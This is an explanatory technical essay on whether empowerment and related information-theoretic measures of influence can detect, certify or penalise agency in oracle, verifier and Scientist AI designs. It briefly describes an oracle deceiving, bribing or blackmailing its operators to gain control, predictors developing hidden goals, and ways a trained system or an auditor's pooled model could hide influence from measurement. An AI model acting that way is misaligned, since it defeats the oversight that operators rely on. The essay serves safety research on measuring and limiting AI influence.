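# Can empowerment and related measures of influence detect and penalise agency in non-agentic AI?

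## Agency, oracles and influence measured in bits

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a system's actions can influence what it later observes or, in some versions, the state of the world. Researchers in artificial life and robotics devised it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for creatures and machines with no particular task. Some researchers now use it to measure agency, roughly the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals.

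The newer use matters when a developer claims that its AI system only predicts, or only checks other systems' work, and is not an agent. A regulator or a customer would like a number that could confirm this. The developer might also want a number that training could reduce, so that the system becomes less of an agent as it learns. Whether empowerment can be either number depends on exactly what the bits measure.

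### Systems that only answer or only check

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. If a commuter asks whether the 8:15 train will be late, the oracle might reply that a ten-minute delay is likely, but it would not book a taxi or write to the commuter's office. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that even such a narrow system is hard to control. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains part of the difficulty. However well an oracle's operators isolate it, its answers still reach them, and a clever enough oracle with a goal of its own could use those answers to deceive, bribe or blackmail them into giving it more control.

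A verifier only assesses a finished item, such as a proof, a plan or a proposed action, and returns a verdict or a probability. For a completed tax return, it might give a 94 per cent probability that the return is free of errors, but the user would have to find and fix any error without its help.

Scientist AI is a design from LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its core is a predictor that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. It can therefore serve as an oracle, or as a verifier that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. Its designers intend it to have no goals.

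An AI designed to be non-agentic may still become agentic in training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training today's assistants to please people also teaches them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the term implicit agency for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified, and they argue formally that their predictor avoids it. When LawZero announced that argument, it stressed that the argument rests on assumptions and concerns only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of larger agentic systems built on the predictor. An independent measurement of implicit agency would be useful.

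### Three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system and how much they let it change the world. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares three machines. A weighing scale only shows a number, a chess-playing robot can also move the pieces in front of it, and a language model connected to the internet can email people, search databases and run code. In the 2025 paper's example, a person with locked-in syndrome has the fewest affordances, since they may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world at all.

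Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred outcome. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing. According to Bengio and colleagues, a classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data does not have it, but the same classifier with double weight on one class does have a preference. This small change does not alter the list of possible outputs.

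The remaining pillar is intelligence: knowledge, memory and the ability to reason, which let a system pick its actions more finely.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the risk of escaping human control, so removing any one should be enough to mitigate "most" categories of that risk. The 2026 paper says only that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the risks. Scientist AI is supposed to have narrow affordances in addition to lacking goal-directedness. The narrow affordances are a backup, since agency comes in degrees and a designer might not eliminate any one pillar completely.

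This argument rests on definitions and examples, not on experimental results, and it has a weakness concerning affordances, which the 2025 paper mentions. An AI confined to an isolated computer still has some affordances because it interacts with its human operators. An oracle is therefore never quite in the position of the locked-in patient, and it is useful to ask how much influence it has.

Empowerment concerns what a system could bring about, regardless of what it does or prefers, so of the three pillars it bears most directly on affordances. The reweighted classifier has gained a preference, but its empowerment stays the same as long as its outputs and their effects do.

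### Mutual information and channel capacity

The mathematics comes from the theory of communication, and a lamp and a switch are enough to explain it.

Someone in a cellar flips a fair coin to decide whether to set a switch on or off. The switch controls a lamp in the hall upstairs. Before looking at the lamp, a person in the hall doesn't know whether the switch is on or off, and both are equally likely. In information theory, this uncertainty is one bit, the amount removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Four equally likely possibilities make two bits, because two such questions are enough to identify one of the four. In general, $n$ equally likely possibilities make $\log_2 n$ bits.

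Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It is the uncertainty about one variable beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains after learning the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If the wiring is sound, the lamp reveals the switch's position, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is cut and the lamp never lights, the mutual information is 0. If the lamp is wrong one time in ten, whether the switch is on or off, it is about 0.53 bits.

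Now suppose that the wiring is sound but the person in the cellar leaves the switch on nine times out of ten. The hall was fairly sure of the switch already, so the lamp tells it less, and the mutual information falls to about 0.47 bits. Nothing has happened to the wire. To describe the wire and not the habits of whoever is using it, one takes the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

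$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

This is the channel capacity. For the sound wire it is 1 bit, however the person in the cellar behaves.

Mutual information and capacity also differ in a way that matters for predictors. Mutual information is symmetric, so the lamp's state gives as much information about the switch as the switch's state gives about the lamp. It therefore cannot distinguish causing an event from foreseeing it. Weather forecasts that nobody reads may share a lot of information with the next day's rain and have no effect on it. An auditor who only logged an oracle's answers next to later events, and computed the mutual information, would penalise accuracy. Capacity avoids this problem if it is computed from the right experiment. As Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in their survey *Empowerment* (2013), one has to intervene by setting the action independently of the circumstances and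 observing what changes. If random forecasts replaced the real ones, the rain would not change, so the forecaster's capacity to influence it would be zero.

### Actions as a channel

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed treating the route from a system's actions to its later observations as a wire of this kind. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they were looking for a drive that would suit any creature. They noticed that chimpanzees seek status, people seek money, and good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. All of them prefer situations in which they could do many different things if they wanted to. The companion paper, *Empowerment*, starts from the psychologist James Gibson's view that animals perceive a place in terms of what it affords them, so empowerment is related to "affordances" in more than vocabulary.

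Counting the available actions would be a poor way to capture this. If an agent has a hundred different actions and the result always looks the same to it, Klyubin and colleagues point out, it has no control at all. They count distinguishable results instead. The actions $A$ are the input to the channel, the later reading of the agent's sensor $S$ is the output, and empowerment is the capacity:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

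For example, a robot on a chequered floor can move one square north, south, east or west, and its sensor reports which square it is on. If it tries to walk into a wall, it stays where it is. Each action has one definite result, and Salge and colleagues show that in such a world the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the robot can reach. On open floor, the four moves lead to four different squares, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave the robot in place, so it can end up on only three squares, the corner itself and its two neighbours, which gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

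| Where the robot stands | Distinct outcomes of one move | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 | 2 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| In a dead end | 2 | 1 bit |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | 0 bits |

A single wall costs the robot nothing, because "stay put" replaces the outcome it has lost. (The robot in the 2005 paper also had a "do nothing" action, which raises the figure on open floor to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, and makes even one wall count.)

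The scores in the table measure potential empowerment, which does not depend on how the robot actually behaves. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between move and outcome under the robot's own policy (the rule by which it picks its actions). If the robot picks its four moves at random with equal chances in the corner, it stays put half the time, and its effective empowerment is 1.5 bits, a little under capacity. If it always goes north, its effective empowerment is zero on every square while its potential empowerment is unchanged, so a system can have high potential empowerment and no effective empowerment.

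The choice of what to observe matters just as much. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open floor and let the agent push it. Over five steps, an agent that could see the box scored up to 7.79 bits near it, against 5.93 bits far away. When they removed the box from the agent's sensor, the score was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box. This is reasonable when empowerment is used to motivate an agent, since control it cannot perceive is of little use to it. But it is awkward for measuring an oracle's influence, because an oracle that never learns what people did with its answers has zero empowerment in the original sense, even if those answers move markets. Measuring its effect on the world requires choosing where in the world to measure.

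An oracle acts by answering, and the capacity of each answer cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers available. An oracle that can say only yes or no therefore has at most 1 bit of influence per answer. The limit is about 6.7 bits for a verifier that returns a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, and about 475 bits for an oracle that writes a hundred characters using only letters and spaces. These limits do not depend on the stakes, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit whether it switches on a lamp or approves a drug.

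### Measuring, certifying and penalising

The inventors of empowerment wanted agents to seek more of it. A developer of oracles would instead want to limit it, and would use the measure for at least one of three purposes, which differ a good deal in difficulty.

Measuring agency is the least demanding use of empowerment and related measures, because the scores only have to rank systems roughly correctly and occasional mistakes are tolerable. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment this way in a toy maze, where scores of 0, 1 and about 1.58 bits mark zero, intermediate and high agency.

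Certifying that agency is low is harder, because the only mistake that matters is underestimating influence, and overlooking a single route of influence is enough to cause it. Capacity is also a maximum, so each way of choosing actions that an auditor tries gives only a lower bound. If an auditor tries a thousand of them and the highest result is 0.2 bits, the system's empowerment is at least 0.2 bits. A certificate needs an upper bound. Counting the possible answers gives one without any testing, which may be good enough for a yes-or-no verifier but is far too high to be useful for a system that writes paragraphs.

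To penalise agency, a developer would subtract some multiple of the score from the reward during training. The score must therefore be practical to compute repeatedly, remain a valid measure when the system is trained to lower it, and be something that training can change. Potential empowerment depends on the available actions and how the world responds to them, not on which action the system picks. If an oracle has a fixed list of answers and a fixed audience, retraining will change which answer it picks but not its potential empowerment. A penalty on potential empowerment can affect training only if current actions change later options, as when the robot can lower its score by walking into a corner. Effective empowerment does respond to training, but the easiest way for an oracle to reduce it to zero is to give the same answer to every question.

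A measure could do the first job well and fail at the other two. Some, but not all, of the disagreement in this field arises because people have different jobs in mind. It helps to distinguish four positions.

- **Influence measures agency.** Wilson and colleagues hold that empowerment tracks how much of an agent a system is, and that the score indicates which methods of governing the system will still work.
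- **An oracle's influence should be capped or penalised.** On this view it matters less whether the oracle is an agent than how much it can do, and the "low-bandwidth" oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke, which may choose only from a short list of answers, is the plainest example.
- **Agency is goal-directedness, not influence.** A system is an agent to the degree that its behaviour is as it is because of the outcomes it brings about, so a dam that holds back a river is not one, while a feeble system scheming for more power is.
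- **A predictor should have no stake in outcomes.** Fornasiere and colleagues would leave the predictor's influence largely unmeasured and arrange its training so that the consequences of its answers never affect what it learns, a requirement they call consequence invariance.

These positions differ on two questions. The first is how to count influence that reaches the world only through people who read an answer and act on it, which is nearly all the influence a well-boxed oracle has. The second is whether a low score still indicates low influence once someone has trained a system to achieve it.

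## How empowerment and controllability are defined and computed

Both questions depend on details that the one-step formula leaves out. An oracle may influence its readers over a long conversation, the effect may arrive weeks later, and readers are much less predictable than the squares of a chequered floor. Researchers have extended empowerment to cover long sequences, delays and noise, but some of their choices can move the same system's score from zero to its maximum.

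### Looking several steps ahead

To measure influence over $n$ steps, one treats the whole sequence of actions as a single input to the channel, and the state after the last action as the output:

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the state at time $t$, $A^n$ is the sequence of the next $n$ actions, and $S_{t+n}$ is the state (or sensor reading) that follows them. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a^n)$ on action sequences.

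In a deterministic world, this reduces to counting, as it did for the robot's single moves. The mutual information is $H(S_{t+n} \mid s) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n, s)$, and the second term is zero because each sequence leads to exactly one state. What remains is the uncertainty about the final state, which is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely. One can always make them equally likely by choosing one sequence for each reachable state and picking among those sequences at random. So if $R_n(s)$ is the set of states reachable in $n$ steps,

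$$E_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

This explains the 5.93 bits that Klyubin and colleagues found far from the box. Their agent had five actions (four moves and staying put), so five steps allowed $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences. But these sequences ended on only 61 different squares, and $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$. In a ten-by-ten maze, the five-step scores ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares).

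A longer horizon can make the score less informative. With enough steps, the agent can get from any of the hundred squares to any other, so every square scores $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. A sensor that records every past action also makes the scores equal, because each action sequence then leads to a different state. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an agent that can do and perceive everything has no reason to prefer one situation to another. The same can happen with an oracle, whose transcript records every past action. If an auditor counts the transcript as part of the state, the score will be the logarithm of the number of possible answers, even if nobody reads them.

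An auditor also cannot find the $n$-step score by adding up one-step scores. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two binary actions and a display. The display shows 0 until both actions are over, then shows 1 if they were different and 0 if they were the same. If coin flips decide both actions, neither action alone gives any information about the display, so each scores zero. Together they determine it, and the two-step score is 1 bit. An audit that tested an oracle's replies one at a time could miss this kind of influence.

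*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) generalises the formula to cover delayed effects. The agent acts for some number of steps, a gap follows, and the output is a sequence of later states instead of a single one.

### Variants of the definition

The distinction between potential and effective empowerment carries over to $n$ steps. If a policy $\pi$ settles its whole sequence of actions in advance, its effective empowerment is at most the potential empowerment,

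$$I^{\pi}(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s) \le E_n(s)$$

because the right-hand side is the maximum over all such policies.

Every version of the formula needs the probabilities with which actions lead to states. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities, and subjective empowerment uses those in somebody's model of the world. For example, suppose the wiring between the cellar switch and the hall lamp is reversed on a random half of days. Someone who knows which kind of day it is can turn the lamp on or off at will and has 1 bit of empowerment. For someone who doesn't know, either switch position lights the lamp half the time, so their empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues cite a general result by Philippe Capdepuy that distinguishing more situations can raise average empowerment but never lower it.

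An auditor also works from a model, which could make an oracle look harmless. Suppose half of an oracle's readers do whatever it recommends and the other half do the opposite. An auditor who pools all the readers will find no influence, but an oracle that can tell the two groups apart has one bit of influence over each reader.

The formula above measures open-loop empowerment, in which the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out whatever happens. In closed-loop empowerment, later actions can depend on earlier observations. Suppose a gust of wind blows a robot to the left or right of a path with equal chance, and the robot can then switch sides or stay where it is. If it has to choose before the gust, it ends up on each side half the time whatever it chooses, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Its empowerment rises to 1 bit if it can see where it has landed before choosing,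 because it can then reliably finish on either side.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, define a closed-loop measure in which the agent chooses among policies instead of fixed action sequences. The closed-loop and open-loop measures are equal in a deterministic world, but they argue that the open-loop measure is likely to underestimate control when noise can push the agent into situations it cannot undo. A chatbot reads each reply before it writes the next message, so the open-loop score is the wrong one to use for certification.

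Belikov uses a robot and a pack of cards to show that closed-loop policies also create a problem for effective empowerment. A dealer turns over one card at a time and stacks the cards on a table, and the robot waves left for red and right for black. After $k$ cards, anyone who looks at the stack can work out every wave, so the waves and the final state share $k$ bits. But the waves have no effect on the cards, so the robot's potential empowerment over them is zero. The inequality above fails because the robot reacts to its surroundings, as any good forecaster does.

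Directed information, which Capdepuy proposed for computing closed-loop empowerment, avoids this. It adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already revealed:

$$I(A^n \to S^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A^i; S_i \mid S^{i-1})$$

Here $A^i$ stands for the first $i$ actions, $S_i$ for the state that follows them, and $S^{i-1}$ for all earlier states. Once the cards already on the table are known, the robot's waves don't help predict the next card, so every term is zero. However, this works only if the recorded states include everything the system has seen. If an oracle has private data about tomorrow's weather, the directed information from its forecasts to the weather will be positive even though the forecasts don't influence the weather, so the auditor still has to randomise the forecasts.

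### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In a noisy world, computing empowerment requires finding the distribution over actions that maximises mutual information, not just counting reachable states. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972.

For example, a system might have two actions. The first always gives outcome 0, and the second gives outcome 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first might be an oracle staying silent, and the second might be the oracle making a recommendation that its reader follows half the time. The algorithm works as follows.

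1. Give both actions a weight of 0.5.
2. Work out the overall probability of each outcome. With these weights, outcome 0 has probability 0.75 and outcome 1 has probability 0.25.
3. For each action $a$, compute how far its own outcomes differ from the overall ones, in bits: $d_a = \sum_s p(s \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the reliable action it is $\log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 0.415$. For the noisy action it is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.75} + \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.25} \approx 0.208$. The weighted average of the two, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information for the current weights.
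4. Multiply each action's weight by $2^{d_a}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The noisy action's weight falls to 0.464.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

| Round | Weight on the noisy action | Average divergence (bits) | Largest divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.317 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.320 | 0.359 |
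| 3 | 0.426 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The noisy action is the only way to produce outcome 1, but it also adds randomness that carries no information, so the best policy uses it slightly less than half the time, at 40 per cent. The resulting capacity is 0.322 bits.

The last column of the table is useful for certification. The average divergence is never above the capacity, and the largest divergence is never below it. After three rounds, one therefore knows that the capacity is between 0.321 and 0.345 bits. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove a general form of this for potential empowerment:

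$$E(s) = \min_{q} \max_{p} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ ranges over the distributions of future states that the agent can bring about, and $q$ is any reference distribution. Any fixed $q$ gives an upper bound on empowerment, as a certificate requires. The inner maximum is hard to compute because the auditor must check every such $p$.

Checking every sequence soon becomes impossible, because $|A|$ actions over $n$ steps make $|A|^n$ sequences. Five actions give about 9.8 million sequences over ten steps and about 95 trillion over twenty. The oracle that writes a hundred letters and spaces has about $10^{143}$ possible answers, and the algorithm requires a prediction of how the world would respond to each one.

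Salge and colleagues describe one shortcut, "impoverished empowerment", which keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to the score and builds longer sequences from the states where those end. Leaving sequences out cannot raise the capacity, so the result is a lower bound.

### Estimates for systems too large to enumerate

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) avoids enumeration by training a neural network to estimate which actions led from a given starting state to a given final state. If the estimates are accurate, the actions must have detectably affected the final state.

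The method uses the symmetry of mutual information, which one can also write as $H(A^n \mid s) - H(A^n \mid S_{t+n}, s)$. The second term depends on the true probabilities of the actions given the outcome, which are unknown. Replacing them with the network's estimates $q$ gives

$$I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A^n \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A^n \mid S_{t+n}, s)\right]$$

The two sides are equal only if the network's estimates are exactly right. In the two-action example with equal weights, a perfect network would give the noisy action a probability of 1 after outcome 1, and the reliable action a probability of two thirds after outcome 0. The estimate on the right-hand side is then 0.311 bits, the true value. If the network is overconfident and gives the reliable action a probability of 0.9 after outcome 0, the estimate drops to 0.094 bits. If it has learned nothing and always gives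 each action a probability of 0.5, the estimate is 0.

Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving this network and improving the distribution over actions. In problems small enough for exact computation, the resulting behaviour matched that of agents using exact empowerment, and the method also worked directly from images. But the estimate may now be too low, either because the network recovers the actions poorly or because the distribution over actions is not the best one. In Belikov's terms, the estimate is at most the effective empowerment, which is at most the potential empowerment. An underestimate does little harm when a robot is looking for good positions, but it matters a great deal when a developer penalises the score.

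Skill-discovery methods use the same quantity to teach an agent a repertoire of behaviours. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random label, which influences how the agent acts. A second network predicts the label from the states the agent reached, and the agent earns reward when the prediction is correct. After enough training, one label might make a simulated robot walk forwards and another might make it turn left. The second network's predictions give a lower bound on the mutual information between labels and states. Each label stands for a whole policy that can react to events, so this is a closed-loop measure, and a forecaster's accuracy does not inflate it.

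Ji and colleagues write that these methods maximise effective empowerment, and that they know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale when states are continuous and high-dimensional. EELMA, which estimates empowerment for language-model agents, also uses the effective version.

Contrastive estimators turn the problem into a multiple-choice test. In the best-known one, InfoNCE, a network receives an action and $N$ outcomes, of which only one really followed from that action, and has to pick it out. If $L$ is the network's average loss in bits, then

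$$I \ge \log_2 N - L$$

The loss cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 N$. With 256 outcomes to choose from, the estimate is at most 8 bits, however large the true value is.

What the bound applies to depends on where the wrong outcomes come from. They should be outcomes of other actions in the same starting state. Belikov points out that programmers often shuffle outcomes from the whole dataset instead, and the estimator then measures a different quantity:

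$$I(S, A; S') = I(S; S') + I(A; S' \mid S)$$

Only the last term measures influence. The term before it measures how well the present state alone predicts the next one, so an oracle in a stable, predictable office could get a high score without affecting anything.

Another estimator, MINE (mutual information neural estimation), trains a network to give high values to actions and outcomes that occurred together and low values to random pairings. In theory, it also gives a lower bound, but it has to average over a limited sample of random pairings, and a few rare pairings can dominate that average. If the sample misses them, the estimate may be above the true value.

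The crudest approach is to sort continuous measurements into bins and count. Salge and colleagues warn that with narrow bins and few samples, each action can appear to have its own outcome, which greatly overstates the mutual information.

| Method | What it estimates | Compared with that quantity's true value |
|---|---|---|
| Blahut–Arimoto, average divergence | Potential empowerment | Below, and exact in the limit |
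| Blahut–Arimoto, largest divergence | Potential empowerment | Above, and exact in the limit |
| Variational bound | Mutual information for the distribution over actions in use | Below |
| Skill discovery | Effective empowerment of the learned skills | Below |
| InfoNCE | Mutual information in the data | Below, and never more than $\log_2 N$ |
| MINE | Mutual information in the data | Below in theory, but small samples can push it above |
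| Binning | Mutual information in the data | Either, and often far above when data are sparse |

Computing the only upper bound in the table requires a complete list of actions. Every method that scales to large systems estimates a lower bound, subject to sampling error. These methods can therefore show that a system has influence, but not that it has little.

### Continuous systems and the controllability Gramian

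A motor can push with any force within a range, so its possible actions can't be listed one by one. Without noise, the capacity would usually be infinite, because a perfect sensor could read a message of any length from the digits of a single push's exact force. To get a finite score, one has to assume some noise and some limit on the size of the inputs.

The usual approach is to assume that small inputs have effects proportional to their size. Apart from an added constant, the later sensor reading is then $y = Fu + z$, where $u$ is the list of inputs, the matrix $F$ describes how strongly each input affects each part of the reading, and $z$ is Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Engineers know how to calculate the capacity of such a channel.

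For example, suppose a cart on a line moves by exactly the input $u$ at each step, so that $x' = x + u$. After three steps its position is $x + u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, which a sensor reads with noise of variance 1. The total power of the inputs, defined as the average of $u_1^2 + u_2^2 + u_3^2$, cannot exceed 3.

Each input has the same effect on the final position, so $F = (1, 1, 1)$. The controllability Gramian, $W = FF^{\top}$, measures how effectively the inputs move the system. Here, $W = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$.

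The best way to use the power is to make all three pushes identical: draw one random number with variance 1 and use it three times. The total push is then three times that number and has a variance of 9, which is the Gramian multiplied by the power. For a Gaussian channel, the capacity is

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{variance due to the inputs}}{\text{variance of the noise}}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 9) \approx 1.66 \text{ bits}$$

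Three independent pushes of variance 1 would use the same power but partly cancel out, so their total would have a variance of only 3, and the mutual information would be 1 bit.

When a system can move in several directions, the Gramian is a matrix, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the strength of the inputs' effect in each independent direction. With noise of variance 1, the capacity is

$$C = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P} \; \sum_i \frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \lambda_i P_i)$$

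where $P_i$ is the share of the total power $P$ that goes to direction $i$. (The eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of $F$. Salge and colleagues and Tiomkin and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, print the formula with the singular values unsquared, which would give the wrong answer for the cart. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, give an equivalent formula that is correct.)

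The rule for dividing the power is called water-filling. It treats power as water poured into a vessel whose floor is at height $1/\lambda_i$ in direction $i$. With eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the floors are at 0.25 and 1. The first 0.75 units of power go to the stronger direction, and any further power is split equally between the two. A total of 3 units brings the water level to 2.125, so the stronger direction gets 1.875 units and the weaker one gets 1.125, and the capacity is about 2.09 bits.

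The assumed power can change which of two situations scores higher. With 0.1 units of power, a situation with one direction of strength 9 scores 0.46 bits, while one with two directions of strength 4 each scores 0.26. With 10 units, the first scores 3.25 bits and the second 4.39. Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, the pendulum has low empowerment when it hangs straight down, but a strong motor creates a ridge of high empowerment there. So a ranking of systems by influence may depend on an assumption about input power, and it is hard to say what "power" would mean for an oracle's sentences.

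Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems, has an older yes-or-no test for controllability. A linear system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. This is true exactly when the Gramian is invertible, which means nonzero when the Gramian is a single number. The cart passes, and so does a cart that responds a thousand times more weakly, with $x' = x + 0.001u$ and a Gramian of 0.000003, because the test sets no limit on the inputs and assumes no noise. With the same power and noise as before, the weaker cart's capacity is only about 0.0000065 bits.

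If a system fails the controllability test, the rank of the Gramian is the number of dimensions that the inputs can control. This rank is always a whole number, whereas empowerment can take any non-negative value and also applies to nonlinear systems. The yes-or-no test is far too strict for certifying low influence, since an oracle with one slightly responsive reader would count as having control over something.

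The linear approximation works when effects are smooth and proportional, but it blurs sudden changes, such as the moment an agent comes within reach of a box it can push. This makes the Gramian less reliable for conversations than for carts and pendulums, since a reader can ignore nine arguments and then be convinced by the tenth.

### Results in robotics and reinforcement learning

A pendulum is a simple example of what maximising empowerment does. Given a model of the physics and no goal, a controller that always moves towards higher empowerment will typically swing the pendulum up and balance it. Tiomkin and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, explain that this happens because empowerment is higher where small actions change the future more. A slight push can make an upright pendulum fall either way, so a controller there can reach many different futures with little effort.

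Empowerment control has been harder with more complicated bodies. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, dropped a simulated one-legged hopping robot so that it fell over. Earlier empowerment controllers test one set of candidate actions to compute the score, then choose the real action separately. The paper's controller uses the same candidate actions for both and plans a whole trajectory. It got the hopper up and kept it stable with no instruction to stand, while a standard empowerment controller failed. The hopper settled into a crouch, which was more controllable than standing straight.

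C-STEP (Daubt and Redder, 2026) uses empowerment to make robots navigate more cautiously. It samples many possible paths from a drone's current position and velocity to estimate the volume of space the drone could reach without a collision. It then multiplies the ordinary reward for approaching the target by the logarithm of this volume, scaled by a safety setting. On 100 simulated maps, the drone succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the ordinary reward and 99 per cent with the most cautious setting, which increased the time it took to clear the obstacle from 6.56 to 7.63 seconds. With a middle setting, the drone spent over 72 per cent less time within ten centimetres of an obstacle and was 18.4 per cent slower. Daubt and Redder did not compare C-STEP with other methods for safe learning, so these figures show only that it improves on the ordinary reward.

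When several agents share an environment, one agent's control can reduce another's. Shah and colleagues joined two simulated pendulums with an elastic tendon and let each maximise its own empowerment. When their motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could end up upright. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to stand upright and use the tendon to hold the other one down. When the right-hand pendulum instead maximised the left-hand one's empowerment, the left-hand one could stand up with motors that had previously been too weak.

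Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that normally line up with their neighbours. As the flock aligned, each agent lost control over its own heading, and average empowerment fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

More empowerment was useful to the agent in all these experiments, but it isn't always. Ji and colleagues studied an agent that learns a set of skills before it knows what its task will be. They prove that in a world with a finite number of states and rewards drawn independently for each state, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum benefit from choosing the best skill once the task is known. This guarantee does not hold in continuous worlds. They construct environments in which an agent can have any number of distinguishable skills, all leading to states within a tiny distance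 of one another. The agent's empowerment grows without limit, while the effect of its choice on any smooth reward shrinks towards zero.

High empowerment, measured in bits, does not necessarily mean high stakes, and a single bit can be enough to approve a drug. Alexander Turner's POWER measure accounts for the value of reachable outcomes by averaging how well an agent could do across many possible goals.

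## The case that empowerment measures agency

Empowerment takes no account of how valuable an outcome is or whether the system wants it. Researchers who use it to measure agency see this as an advantage. The alternative is to test whether a system pursues particular goals, but a developer worried about implicit agency doesn't know which goals to test for. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) make a similar argument about benchmarks in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. People choose the tasks in a benchmark, so a model that pursues something else may escape notice. An empowerment estimate requires only a record of what a system observed, what it did and what happened afterwards.

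The measure is also very general. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that a system and its surroundings take turns, with the system producing one of a finite set of actions and the surroundings returning one of a finite set of observations. This describes a caterpillar, a thermostat and a chatbot equally well. A system whose actions have no effect scores zero, which fits ordinary usage, since most people would hesitate to call a machine an agent if its outputs weren't connected to anything, however clever its internal calculations.

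Wilson and colleagues add a theory of what the score measures. They reject the common practice of ranking AI systems by level of autonomy, as engineers do with self-driving cars. A single ranking is misleading because a robot may need no help on a tidy factory floor but constant help in a crowded street. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, they hold that an agent acts on its own beliefs and desires, that its actions make sense in light of them, and that an observer can use them to explain what the agent does.

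Wilson and colleagues then design a system to meet these conditions using active inference, a theory from neuroscience. An active inference agent has explicit probabilities for the possible states of the world and explicit preferences among observations. It chooses actions that are likely to bring about preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty. Their main hypothesis is that exploring raises empowerment, because an agent that understands its surroundings better can control them better. Exploring also depends on empowerment, since an agent with no control over what it observes can't go looking for information.

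### The T-maze

To illustrate this, Wilson and colleagues use a small maze with a piece of cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. A coin flip decides which is on the left. The agent makes two moves, and each time it can go left, go right or visit a cue that points to the cheese. Once the agent enters an arm, it is trapped there and keeps observing the same cheese or shock whatever it does.

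| Moment | If it goes left | If it goes right | If it visits the cue | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | Cheese or shock | Cheese or shock | Sign pointing left or right | 1 bit |
| In the trap, with the cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese | 0 bits |
| After the sign has pointed right | Shock | Cheese | Sign pointing right | 1.585 bits |

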